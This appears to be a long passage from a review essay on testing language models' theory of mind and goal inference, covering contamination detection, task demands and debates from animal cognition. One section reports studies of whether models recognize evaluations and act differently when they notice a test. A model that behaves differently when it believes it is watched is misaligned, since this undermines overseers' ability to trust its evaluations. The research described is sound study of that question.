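Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The first method could work on sets the size of a typical benchmark, but it needed comparison text that was unseen and otherwise very similar. Its final test used at least 1,000 texts, far more than the 40 or so items in a typical goal test. The method based on sample items often couldn't distinguish items the model had trained on from unseen ones in the same collection.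 Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

A finding of "no contamination" may therefore mean only that the method was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of seen items that a method can reliably detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

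Here m is the number of items, and e is the difference between the method's average scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. The 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting contamination and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 40 items and e = 1, the method has that 80% chance only if the model has seen at least about 39% of the items. With e = 0.3, the formula gives 131%, so the chance of detection would be below 80% even if the model had seen every item.

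These figures assume many clean items for comparison. With only 40, the 39% rises to 56%. Shihab and colleagues also found the formula unreliable for small samples, so it is more useful for ruling out hopeless checks than for planning good ones. Repeating the same items doesn't increase m.

Another approach is to ask the model to reproduce test material. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark built from existing stories, asked models to produce an example from the original benchmarks and to continue a story from its first sentence. It found no sign that the models had memorized the sampled stories.

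Even a successful continuation would not have shown memorization without a comparison. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes an experiment that prompted the model OLMo 2 to reproduce passages that were already in the prompt. The model behaved the same way with Wikipedia articles from its training data and with articles written later, so reproducing a passage was not evidence that it had memorized it. Likewise, a model that completes "he wanted to pull it" with "apart" may be making a sensible guess. The tester should check whether it does equally well with an unpublished story.

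Failing to recite an item doesn't show that the model hasn't seen it, either. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of 180 papers but didn't get a single effect size approximately right. To pass a goal test, a model needs to remember much less than an effect size. It could forget that eight of Meltzoff's ten toddlers pulled the dumbbell apart and still remember what they were supposed to do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result for a particular method and level of access to the model, and warns that detectors perform worse when the training text contained a paraphrase.

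### Models whose training text is known

The developers of OLMo have released its training data, so a researcher can search it for a test item. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* suggests this as a next step but notes that complete assurance might require a custom-made model. A search can find a copy of the dumbbell story, but the model will still have learned from thousands of discussions of similar experiments.

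Training a small model only on selected text can keep out discussions of the tests. *BabyReasoningBench* tested two models trained on 10 million and 100 million words, including speech to children. Frank estimates that a child might hear a million words a month, so these totals equal roughly ten months and eight years of hearing language. The two models averaged 52% and 54% on 19 tasks.

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from short descriptions of the classic experiments, and a researcher then checked and edited them. The small models weren't trained on the developmental literature, but GPT-5.2 was, so its questions may follow the textbook versions closely. Anyone who gave them to GPT-5.2 would be testing it on its own writing. Each task also had only 11 questions, so one answer changes a score by nine points. On one causal task, the smaller model scored 82% and the larger one 18%.

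None of the 19 tasks directly tests whether a model can infer a goal from a failed attempt. Even if one did, a small model's low score would be weak evidence about a model trained on far more text. A small model's success would be more useful, because a model whose training data didn't describe such experiments couldn't have passed through familiarity with them.

Open models also let researchers examine the effect of later training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training. In the largest version tested, later training markedly improved accuracy on false-belief stories that ended with where a character "looks", but hardly changed it on stories that ended with what the character "thinks".

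This narrows the search for false-belief tests to the later training, but it doesn't show that they were there, since general practice in answering questions could also have helped. Outsiders can't narrow the search this way for most commercial models, because the companies don't release the earlier versions.

### When familiarity lowers the score

Contamination can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that recognizes a famous story may give the original answer even though the tester has changed the facts. This is one explanation for GPT-3.5's failures on Ullman's altered stories, and it fits Claude's description of a newer altered story as a "classic false belief task".

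Training also provides some evidence of this. Late in the first stage of OLMo 2's training, Rivière and colleagues saw its accuracy drop suddenly on some true-belief stories while rising on false-belief stories. They think the model was relying too much on surface features such as the word "thinks". It may have learned that characters in these stories are usually wrong.

The other explanation is that models have trouble working out what people can see, which is how Gandhi and colleagues explained GPT-4's errors. A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, cited by Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*, supports this explanation for many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

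A tester can separate these explanations by making the same change to a famous story and an obscure one. Suppose a man checks toys for a nursery. He grips a dumbbell-shaped toy by its ends and pulls, but his hands slip off. He pulls twice more, the toy holds, and he puts it in the box for toys that have passed. He was making sure that it wouldn't come apart. In the matching story, a woman tugs three times on the ropes of a new swing, the ropes hold, and she lets her daughter get on. If a model correctly explains why the woman tugged but says that the man wanted to pull the toy apart, it is probably recalling Meltzoff's experiment. If it gets both stories wrong, the problem is more likely its reasoning about goals.

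### Recognizing a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested without identifying the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest commercial model from each company did better than its predecessors.

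Because the researchers asked the models directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models notice on their own. The scores also don't show that models behave differently when they notice a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes two other 2026 studies of that question. According to one, a reasoning model that remarks on being tested behaves much as it otherwise would. The other found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

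For a goal task, a model that recognizes it is being tested is less of a problem than one that recognizes the paradigm. Four flat sentences about Ana and a cup, followed by "What was Ana trying to do?", are easy to recognize as a test, but knowing this doesn't give the model the answer. It might make the model expect a trick and choose the less usual goal, which is another reason to include scenes where the character has the usual goal.

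A tester can also make the question less recognizable by asking for a decision instead of an interpretation. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on simulated conversations in which one character says something like "Can you open the window?" They varied whether each character knew that the handle was broken. They asked what the listener would do next rather than what the speaker meant, partly because the model might have learned what such sentences usually mean.

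This makes a remembered interpretation less useful, but it doesn't remove paradigm familiarity, because the stories still follow the false-belief pattern. It also makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini often chose an action that didn't fit the characters' beliefs, but it could have gone wrong in working out those beliefs, the meaning of the request or a suitable response.

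## When a failure reflects the task and not the ability

Dogs are good at finding a treat they have just watched someone hide, but they once seemed to lack object permanence because they did badly on a harder task that children solve by about age two. In that task, the experimenter carries the treat behind a screen in a small container and leaves the treat there. Voudouris and colleagues recount that the dogs had followed the container instead of the treat.

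### What tripped up the dogs

Müller and colleagues (2014), whom Voudouris and colleagues cite, tested whether the container itself could be the problem. They found that using such a container lowered dogs' scores even when the dogs could see where the object went. Dogs normally do well on tasks of that kind, so a lack of object permanence can't explain the drop.

Other tests leave out the container. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, report that dogs look longer when a screen seems to pass through an object behind it or when an object seems to have changed colour or size while hidden. These results suggest that dogs remember hidden objects, but they don't show that dogs can work out where an object went while it was out of sight, which the original task also required.

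Experimenters have also put food in one of two identical boxes at the ends of a beam, then turned the beam while the dog watched. After a half turn, which swapped the boxes, dogs chose the right box only 34% of the time, worse than guessing. After a quarter turn, which moved both boxes to new places, they chose correctly 82% of the time. When a barrier hid the quarter turn, they were right 53% of the time, so the smell of the food and cues from the experimenter can't explain their success when they saw the turn.

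The half turn probably misleads dogs because the scene looks the same afterwards, with a box still standing where the food used to be. The quarter turn avoids this problem, but a dog could pass that version just by watching a box it associates with food, without keeping track of the food itself. Removing an obstacle from a task may therefore also let a subject pass without the ability being tested.

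Researchers have disputed whether dogs can follow an object's unseen movements at all. Some dogs that seemed to pass the original task may have used the final position of the container or the experimenter as a clue, so the container could raise scores as well as lower them.

The testing environment can also affect scores. Critics of ape research suspected that cages and bars put apes at a disadvantage. In *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, Clark and Leavens (2019) tested for this effect in dogs by putting some of them in a child's playpen. When they tested the same dogs with and without the playpen, the playpen didn't affect how well the dogs followed a pointing hand to the right cup. When they used different dogs in each condition, those in the playpen did no better than chance. In both experiments, the playpen made dogs more likely to choose no cup. A score that counts only correct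 choices would not distinguish dogs that misread the pointing from dogs that didn't choose.

### The same knowledge measured in two ways

Psychologists call obstacles like the container auxiliary task demands. Hu and Frank distinguish removing a demand from making a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the child must also understand a story. In a goal test, a subtler reach makes the goal harder to infer, while asking for exactly ten goals with probabilities that add up to 1, as Ying and colleagues asked of Gemini, adds a demand.

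Hu and Frank measured the effect of such demands on 13 open-weight language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. Both methods require the same knowledge of English, but the second also requires the model to understand the question and apply that knowledge to it. In a similar test of word prediction, they measured the probability of a passage's last word, either directly or after asking the model which word was likely to come next.

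They also compared choosing an answer with producing one. The models either completed number patterns and trick problems or chose among possible answers. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer that comes to mind for the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50.

The models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap was smaller in larger models. This narrowing was statistically reliable for number patterns, word prediction and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. The gap also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained. Its ability to predict words showed up early when the researchers read the probabilities directly, but emerged more slowly when they asked a question.

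For the tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds:

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

Here a is the share of correct answers with the less demanding method, and b is the share with the more demanding one. When models choose an answer in one method and produce it in the other, guessing alone can make the gap smaller for a larger model. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 20% of the problems and a large one knows 80%. Neither has trouble with either format, and when choosing between two options, both guess if they don't know the answer. The small model scores 20% when it produces answers and 60% when it chooses them, a gap of 1.79. The large model scores 80% and 90%, a gap of 0.81.

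Guessing can't explain the grammar result in this way, because both methods had the model choose between two sentences. Nor can it explain the word-prediction result, because that comparison used probabilities instead of right or wrong answers. These two results are better evidence that a model can fail an explicit question despite having the ability it tests. All 13 models were base models, which lack the later training that teaches chatbots to answer questions, so the gap between methods may be much smaller in a current chatbot. The finding matters most to anyone testing small models trained on about as many words as a child hears.

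### A model that would not commit to an answer

A language model may understand a question and still not give the answer the tester is looking for. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo et al., 2024) reports an example from 2023, in models that much stronger ones have since replaced. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B each took five tests 15 times. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and stories about such things as misdirection, and 250 people took them for comparison. For the four tests that were already public, the researchers also wrote new items with the same logic and different content.

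GPT-4 did as well as people or better on every test except faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often answered that the story didn't make this clear. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses. GPT-4's scores on the new stories didn't differ reliably from its scores on the published ones.

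Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might have generated several possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might have identified the most likely one but been too cautious to commit to it. To distinguish between these, they asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and it gave the expected answer every time.

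That perfect score could be misleading. The speaker is ignorant in every faux pas story, so a model that always attributes ignorance would get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, much as people's did. Of its 90 responses to the neutral version, 42 were unsure, compared with 6 of 90 when the remark suggested ignorance and 17 of 90 when it suggested knowledge.

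LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one session. On the new stories, it didn't distinguish the neutral version from the one in which the speaker seemed to know. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. The original scores had therefore understated GPT-4's ability and overstated LLaMA2-70B's.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was cautious because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements. The scoring rule also contributed to the failure. Readers aren't told what Lisa knew, so "unclear" is a defensible answer to the original question, even though most people would assume that a friend wouldn't knowingly insult someone's new curtains.

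### Asking what someone was trying to do

Questions about intent invite the same caution, because an action rarely shows for certain what someone wanted. In the kitchen scene, one reach towards the shelf with a used paper cup made the shelf the more likely goal, but with a probability of only 65%. A model that answers "It's unclear what Ana wanted" may also have judged the shelf more likely but declined to name it as her goal. The tester should therefore ask which goal is most likely.

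Some scenes should leave the goal open, for instance by having Ana stand still with a cup that could belong in either place. If a model's answers favour neither place in those scenes, but it answers "the shelf" after Ana reaches towards the shelf twice, the reaches are evidently affecting its answer. The new question also needs the scenes in which Ana reaches across to the bin, so that a model can't get a perfect score by always answering "the shelf".

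A model could also fail because its answer to a question about intent isn't in the form the tester expects. "She wanted to tidy up" is a reasonable description of what Ana was doing, but it leaves unclear whether she was aiming for the shelf or the bin. The tester can fix this without hinting at the answer by asking where she was trying to put the cup. Asking why she lifted the cup towards the shelf would also fix it, but would give away the most important evidence.

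### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf describe two errors that lead researchers to underrate language models. One is auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability. Such reasons include task demands and too little computation. A model that fails when it must answer immediately may succeed if it can write out intermediate steps, just as a student may need pen and paper to solve a problem.

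A third possible reason is interference inside the model. In small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), answers memorized early in training can keep causing errors after the network has learned a general method. In a goal test, a habit of naming the usual place for a cup might similarly override a correct inference from the reach. Millière and Rathkopf reject the objection that an ability so easily overridden is just a fragile one, because the general method exists and researchers can isolate it. This is a good reply for networks in which researchers have found the method, but without such evidence, interference is only a guess.

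Comparisons between people and models are especially vulnerable to auxiliary oversight. Hu and Frank cite Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) on how to make them "species-fair". For Millière and Rathkopf, this means that people and models must face similar auxiliary demands. They describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

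Testers should also give people the items that models fail. Ullman changed false-belief stories, for example by making the containers transparent. When Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people stories with changes of this kind, people failed on half of the changes, though researchers had assumed they would have no trouble with Ullman's. The GPT models did badly too, but failing on a change that people also fail is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability people have.

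The other error is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a working method just because it differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general method of addition that differs from the human one. It can still add, unlike a model that has only memorized a long list of sums. By the same standard, it doesn't matter if a model infers Ana's goal without imagining itself in her position, as long as its method also works with unfamiliar objects, unusual goals and misleading outcomes. A method that works only for china cups is a shortcut, even if people sometimes use it.

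### When every failure has an excuse

These arguments can go too far. After any failed test, a model's defender can suggest that the format was awkward, the question was unclear, the model was too cautious or it needed more time to think. If the defender can bring up a new task demand after every failure, no result can count against the claim that the model understands goals.

Millière and Rathkopf limit such excuses by requiring that an auxiliary demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested, but people can disagree about whether a demand is separate. Language models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this to mean that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled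 version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Someone could argue that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle. Their explanation can still be tested, because it implies that a model with a counting tool should do about as well with the scrambled alphabet as with the usual one.

In a goal test, writing the answer in a fixed format is clearly separate from inferring the goal. But an observer infers Ana's goal by weighing her reach against the usual place for a paper cup, so this weighing is part of the ability being tested. A prompt that tells the model to ignore where cups usually go would do part of the inference for it, and a better score with that prompt wouldn't show that the earlier failure was due to the task rather than the ability.

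### A rule for excusing a failure

The tester should name the suspected demand before running the new version, and say which scores should change once that demand is removed. Otherwise the tester can keep trying new wordings until one works. A model that guesses between two goals on 40 items will get at least 26 right about 4% of the time. If a tester tries 20 wordings and the guesses are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one wording produces a score that high. A tester who finds a promising wording by trial and error should test it again on new scenes.

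The tester should then remove the demand for every subject, including the people in the comparison group. The researchers who let children press a handprint but still made apes point removed the demand for only one group. If people and the model improve by the same amount without the demand, it made the task harder but doesn't explain why the model did worse than people.

The last step is to check that results in the control condition don't improve by the same amount. Suppose Ana reaches towards the shelf twice with a used paper cup, which then falls into the bin. The model often answers that her goal is unclear, and the tester suspects that this answer is too cautious. The new question asks whether the shelf or the bin is the more likely goal. In the control, Ana holds the same cup but doesn't reach for anything. The numbers below are invented.

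| Question | Names the shelf after two reaches | Names the shelf when there is no reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 40% | 5% |
| New question, if caution was the problem | 90% | 10% |
| New question, if the wording favours the shelf | 90% | 55% |

In the last two rows, the score after two reaches rises by 50 points. In the middle row, the control rises by only five points, so the new question has mostly helped the model report what it inferred from the reaches. In the bottom row, the control also rises by 50 points. There, the new question has made the model more likely to answer "the shelf" whatever Ana does, so the higher score gives no reason to attribute the original failure to the task.

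If the score after two reaches doesn't rise at all, the tester should count the failure against the model. The tester can still suspect that another demand of the task caused the failure, but should name that demand in advance and test it on new scenes. Each alternative explanation that fails makes it more likely that the model can't infer the goal.

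## Lean and rich interpretations of a correct answer

Even if a language model passed every test described so far, people could still disagree about why. For example, it might answer "the shelf" after Ana has twice lifted a used paper cup towards the shelf, and "the bin" after she has twice reached towards the bin. A rich interpretation is that the model worked out what she was trying to do, while a lean one is that it learned from many stories that people who move something towards a place usually mean to put it there. Animal psychologists have argued about how to choose between such explanations since the 1890s.

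### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule for choosing between lean and rich interpretations comes from the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. He wrote in 1894 that we may never interpret an action as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". For example, Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, as if it understood latches. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and had then learned to repeat what worked.

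Morgan based his canon on an argument about evolution. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so an animal may have only the lower ones, and we need good evidence before assuming more. We can credit our neighbours with higher faculties more readily because we already know that people have both. Most psychologists now read the canon as a rule of parsimony, which means preferring the simplest explanation. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, points out that Morgan explicitly rejected this reading, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Morgan thought that crediting an animal with reason was often the simpler explanation, just as an earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado's canyon than ages of erosion.

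Others treat the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, and people do tend to attribute minds to things that lack them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports a 1944 experiment in which almost everyone who watched a film of three moving shapes described them in human terms, such as fighting or chasing each other. But Morgan's method was to study one's own mind first and then interpret animals by analogy with it, so it always involved some anthropomorphism. Guarding against anthropomorphism also does not prevent the opposite error of overlooking an ability that an animal has.

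Several philosophers would rather drop the canon. Simon Fitzpatrick argued in 2008 against any "blanket bias" towards lower explanations, partly because different kinds of simplicity favour different conclusions. Elliott Sober makes a similar point about evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor, so the hypothesis that both can reason about causes may require fewer evolutionary changes, even though it gives chimpanzees an extra mental process. Sober thinks parsimony is a good guide only when background facts about the particular case justify using it. He writes that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism" if experiments can separate the competing explanations.

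Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine definitions of a simple mental process and shows that they conflict. Learning by association, for example, is simple in that it is common among animals, but it can take a lot of experience. Understanding other minds is rarer, but might produce the same behaviour with less learning. Voudouris would use simplicity to think of new explanations but not to choose between them. In one case, researchers wrote two computer programs to explain how jays and other crows store food. One replayed memories of past visits to a hiding place, and the other just adjusted its preferences after each success or failure. Looking for a simpler explanation had produced the second program, which was a serious rival to the first because both could account for the results of 28 experiments.

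### Killjoy explanations and idealized people

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defends "killjoy" explanations of clever animal behaviour. A crow that seems to solve a problem by insight may be relying on its natural behaviour and cues in its surroundings, and a chimpanzee that seems to understand minds may be using innate and learned rules about what happens in social situations. Shettleworth adds that simple and unconscious processes also explain more human behaviour than we tend to think.

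Csibra and Gergely think that people often recognize the goals of routine actions by association. A model that does the same has not yet shown that it can infer unusual goals, but neither has a person who answers the same items that way.

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes an error that Morgan's canon doesn't prevent, which he calls "anthropofabulation". Someone makes this error when they require animals to match human ability but exaggerate what humans normally do. Buckner's main target is the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who requires animals to show an abstract understanding of mental states that works across many situations. Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on that ability in most everyday interactions.

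Buckner's remedy comes from the philosopher David Hume, who argued that when people and animals do the same thing, we should explain it in the same way. Buckner takes this to mean that we should set criteria that apply fairly to both and be equally sceptical about both. Perfect accuracy isn't a fair criterion. An animal that flees at the slightest sign of anger will often flee unnecessarily, but this may be sensible if missing real anger could kill it. This is another reason to give people the items that models fail.

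### Povinelli's argument

Povinelli's own argument would, if correct, make most tests of mind-reading useless. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, start from the assumption that chimpanzees sort behaviour into categories. A chimpanzee that sees another with pursed lips and bristling hair recognizes a threat and expects a charge. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Nobody can see a mental state, so an animal that attributes one has to infer it from behaviour.
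2. To make that inference, the animal must already recognize the relevant kind of behaviour.
3. An animal that recognizes the behaviour and knows what usually follows it can predict what the other animal will do.
4. The prediction therefore doesn't require a mental state, and a correct prediction can't show that the animal attributed one.

Povinelli and Vonk apply this to an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The low-ranking chimpanzee approached the food more often if the dominant hadn't seen where it was. It may have understood what the dominant knew, or it may have followed a rule that dominants go after food they were facing when someone hid it. In one control, the experimenters swapped the dominant that had watched for one that hadn't. The same rule covers this case, because the new dominant wasn't there when the food was hidden.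 Povinelli and Vonk conclude that each control will lead to another, with no end in sight.

They include accidental spilling and deliberate pouring among the behaviours that raise this problem, so the argument applies to intentions as well as knowledge. But goal understanding doesn't require attributing mental states, so a model that worked out Ana's goal by taking the teleological stance would understand it even if Povinelli is right. The model's score would be misleading if it instead used a narrower rule, such as naming whichever place the cup came closest to. Such a rule will give the wrong answer in some scenes.

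### Replies to the argument

Call and Tomasello's point was that each result would need its own rule. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers raised another objection in 2013, that sceptics think of the rule only after seeing the result. This is a good objection when it is true, because an explanation that would have fitted any result did not predict the one that occurred. It doesn't apply to a rule that a sceptic states before the experiment.

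Andrew Whiten suggested looking for an "intervening variable", a single internal state that connects many cues with many responses. Suppose four cues can show that a rival has seen some food, and an animal can respond in three ways. An animal with a separate rule for each combination needs 4 × 3 = 12 rules. An animal needs only 4 + 3 = 7 connections if all four cues affect one internal state that controls all three responses. If an animal with this internal state learns a fifth cue, it should immediately use it for all three responses, while an animal with separate rules should have to learn each response separately.

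*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Whiten's suggestion as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. It still might not satisfy Povinelli and Vonk. They agree that chimpanzees have internal states of some kind, but they would ask whether the state in question represents what the rival has seen or only a category of behaviour.

### The goggles test

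Povinelli and Vonk thought a different kind of experiment could avoid the problem, and adapted one that Cecilia Heyes had suggested. A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets that fit over its head. It can see through the blue one when wearing it, but not through the red one. It then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg from either. It has never seen anyone else wear the buckets, so it can't have learned how people behave when wearing either one. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it is probably using its own experience to work out who can see.

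Researchers call this the goggles test. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) first let chimpanzees find out whether an object was opaque or see-through. During the test, the object always looked opaque to the chimpanzees, so they had to remember which it was. They used this experience when competing with a person, but not when the researchers measured whether they followed the person's gaze.

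Fumihiro Kano and colleagues combined the goggles test with a false-belief test in 2019. Some apes learned that a new barrier was opaque, while others learned that an identical-looking one was see-through. Both groups then watched a film in which a man saw where an object was, went behind the barrier and came back after someone had taken the object away. Only the apes who had experienced the barrier as opaque looked towards the place where he would wrongly expect to find the object. The man behaved identically for both groups, so a rule based only on his behaviour can't explain the difference. Kano still planned to test further explanations that don't involve mental states, according to Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019).

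One such explanation is that the apes had learned, without thinking about what anyone sees, that nobody can respond to events behind this barrier. This is less convincing than the earlier behaviour rules because the apes would have to extend a fact about themselves to someone else. Animals can also fail the test, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* shows.

Marta Halina doesn't think researchers need a special test to answer Povinelli. *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (Halina, 2015) describes a long dispute over whether positive results are evidence that animals read minds. In another paper that year, she argues that Povinelli's problem is a version of a general problem in science. Any theory about something unobservable uses it to connect one set of observations with another, so a critic can always keep the connections and drop the unobservable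 thing. If this were a good reason to reject mind-reading in chimpanzees, it would be an equally good reason to reject electrons. The argument would also apply to people. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses explanations of human behaviour that replace mind-reading with clever behaviour-reading.

Given Halina's reply, researchers don't need an experiment that no behaviour rule could match, but they still need to test the rules that critics have proposed.

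### The same dispute about infants

Infant researchers had a similar argument. Haith objected in 1998 that researchers were using looking-time methods, developed to study perception, to credit infants with reasoning. An infant might look longer at an event because it is new or because some trace of what the infant saw earlier remains. He also thought researchers too often treated a concept as something an infant either has or lacks, when infants may have only part of it. Spelke defended richer interpretations and argued that experimenters could test the perceptual explanations as well.

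The detour experiment did this for one perceptual explanation, a preference for novelty. Its result does not support the view that infants' looking always reflects sophisticated reasoning.

In 2005 Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman raised a problem like Povinelli's. Infants of 15 months had looked longer when a woman searched for a toy somewhere other than where she had last seen it. Perner and Ruffman suggested that the infants might just have a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave 18-month-olds a version of the goggles test, using blindfolds. Some infants first wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore one that looked the same but let them see. When an actor then wore a blindfold while a toy moved, only the infants who had worn the opaque one expected the actor to have a false belief. There is more reason to trust the study's design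 than its result, because other laboratories have since had trouble replicating several studies that measure where infants look in anticipation.

### What "simpler" means for a language model

Morgan's canon is even harder to apply to language models than to animals. Morgan relied on the idea that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, but a model has no such ancestry. Learning by association is common among animals, which gives us some reason to expect it in a new species but no direct reason to expect it in a neural network trained on text.

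A memorized script usually counts as the lean explanation of a model's answer, but storing enough scripts can take far more memory than working out the answer. Suppose a tester could write scenes using 1,000 objects and 20 places, with a person in each scene moving one object towards one of two places. There are 190 pairs of places, so a complete list of answers would need 1,000 × 190 × 2 = 380,000 entries. A system that infers goals could instead store how often each object belongs in each place, which takes 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 numbers, and combine them with one rule about how people move. It would need about a nineteenth of the storage.

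The lean method that needs the least storage would be to record one usual place for each object, which takes only 1,000 entries. But it gives the wrong answer for the paper cup when Ana wants it on the shelf, so it fails some of the items. A lean method that passes all of them needs a huge list. We can't tell from this which method a particular model uses, because large models have plenty of room for long lists, and training can also produce general methods, as it did in the small networks that learned modular addition.

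A narrower version of the canon is still useful. The Open Encyclopedia suggests ruling out a simple process first when there is independent evidence that the subject has it. We know that language models can recite passages and complete familiar phrases, so a tester should check whether these abilities explain a correct answer. That reason for checking would apply even if the abilities turned out to be more complicated than inferring a goal.

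### Using psychological terms for machines

Some researchers think psychological terms are useful for describing language models even if we don't know exactly what happens inside them. *Machine Psychology (2023)* argues that these terms can help explain what models do, and points out that terms for human mental states don't correspond to specific sets of neurons either. On this view, saying that a model "infers Ana's goal" could be justified if it helps us predict the model's answers about new scenes.

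Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, accept that such terms can be appropriate but want AI researchers to follow psychologists' standards of evidence. Words such as "agency" can also suggest that a machine has a certain moral status, which a test score doesn't establish. Examining the machine doesn't necessarily settle which word to use, because psychologists still disagree about what theory of mind involves in adult humans.

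Shevlin and Halina's main example is ToMnet, a 2018 neural network that learned to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. It passed a false-belief test after training only on the behaviour of such agents. They say that psychologists would call this behaviour-reading, and conclude that a system can pass traditional tests without attributing mental states. ToMnet is a good demonstration because researchers know what it was trained on, which they never fully know for a chimpanzee. But knowing its training data doesn't show how it made its predictions. Children also learn about other people from their behaviour, and that doesn't mean children never come to think about minds.

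A more recent criticism concerns Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of human thought. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse the developers of an "ascription fallacy", assuming that a system works as people do because it gives the same answers. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we should expect a close match whatever its internal workings.

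The LAPITHS framework for judging such claims combines three scores, each from 0 to 1. Centaur got 0.96 for matching human performance on a task with two linked choices, 0.37 for generality, and 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning describe. Its total was 0.42, with the last score given half the weight.

The researchers also gave other language models material about the task to consult, without training them on human decisions. They then measured each model's error in predicting people's choices. A perfect score is 0, and tossing a coin would give 0.693. Centaur's error was 0.51 and the best other model's was 0.54, although the researchers had to estimate the two figures differently. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the material, the best other model's error rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688. The close match therefore depended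 heavily on what the models could look up, which makes it weaker evidence that Centaur's special training was unnecessary.

Da Pelo and colleagues are right that a model giving the same answers as people doesn't show that it uses the same mechanisms. But their framework is designed to judge whether a model helps explain human thought, and a model that doesn't could still infer goals. Centaur lost marks for having no human-like memory limit and no ability to move or sense its surroundings. A model needs neither to work out why Ana lifted a cup, so dismissing its method for lacking them would be mechanistic chauvinism.

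### Comparing mechanisms on new items

A tester can list the specific mechanisms that might explain the model's answers and find new items for which those mechanisms would produce different answers, instead of asking whether a lean or a rich explanation should be the default.

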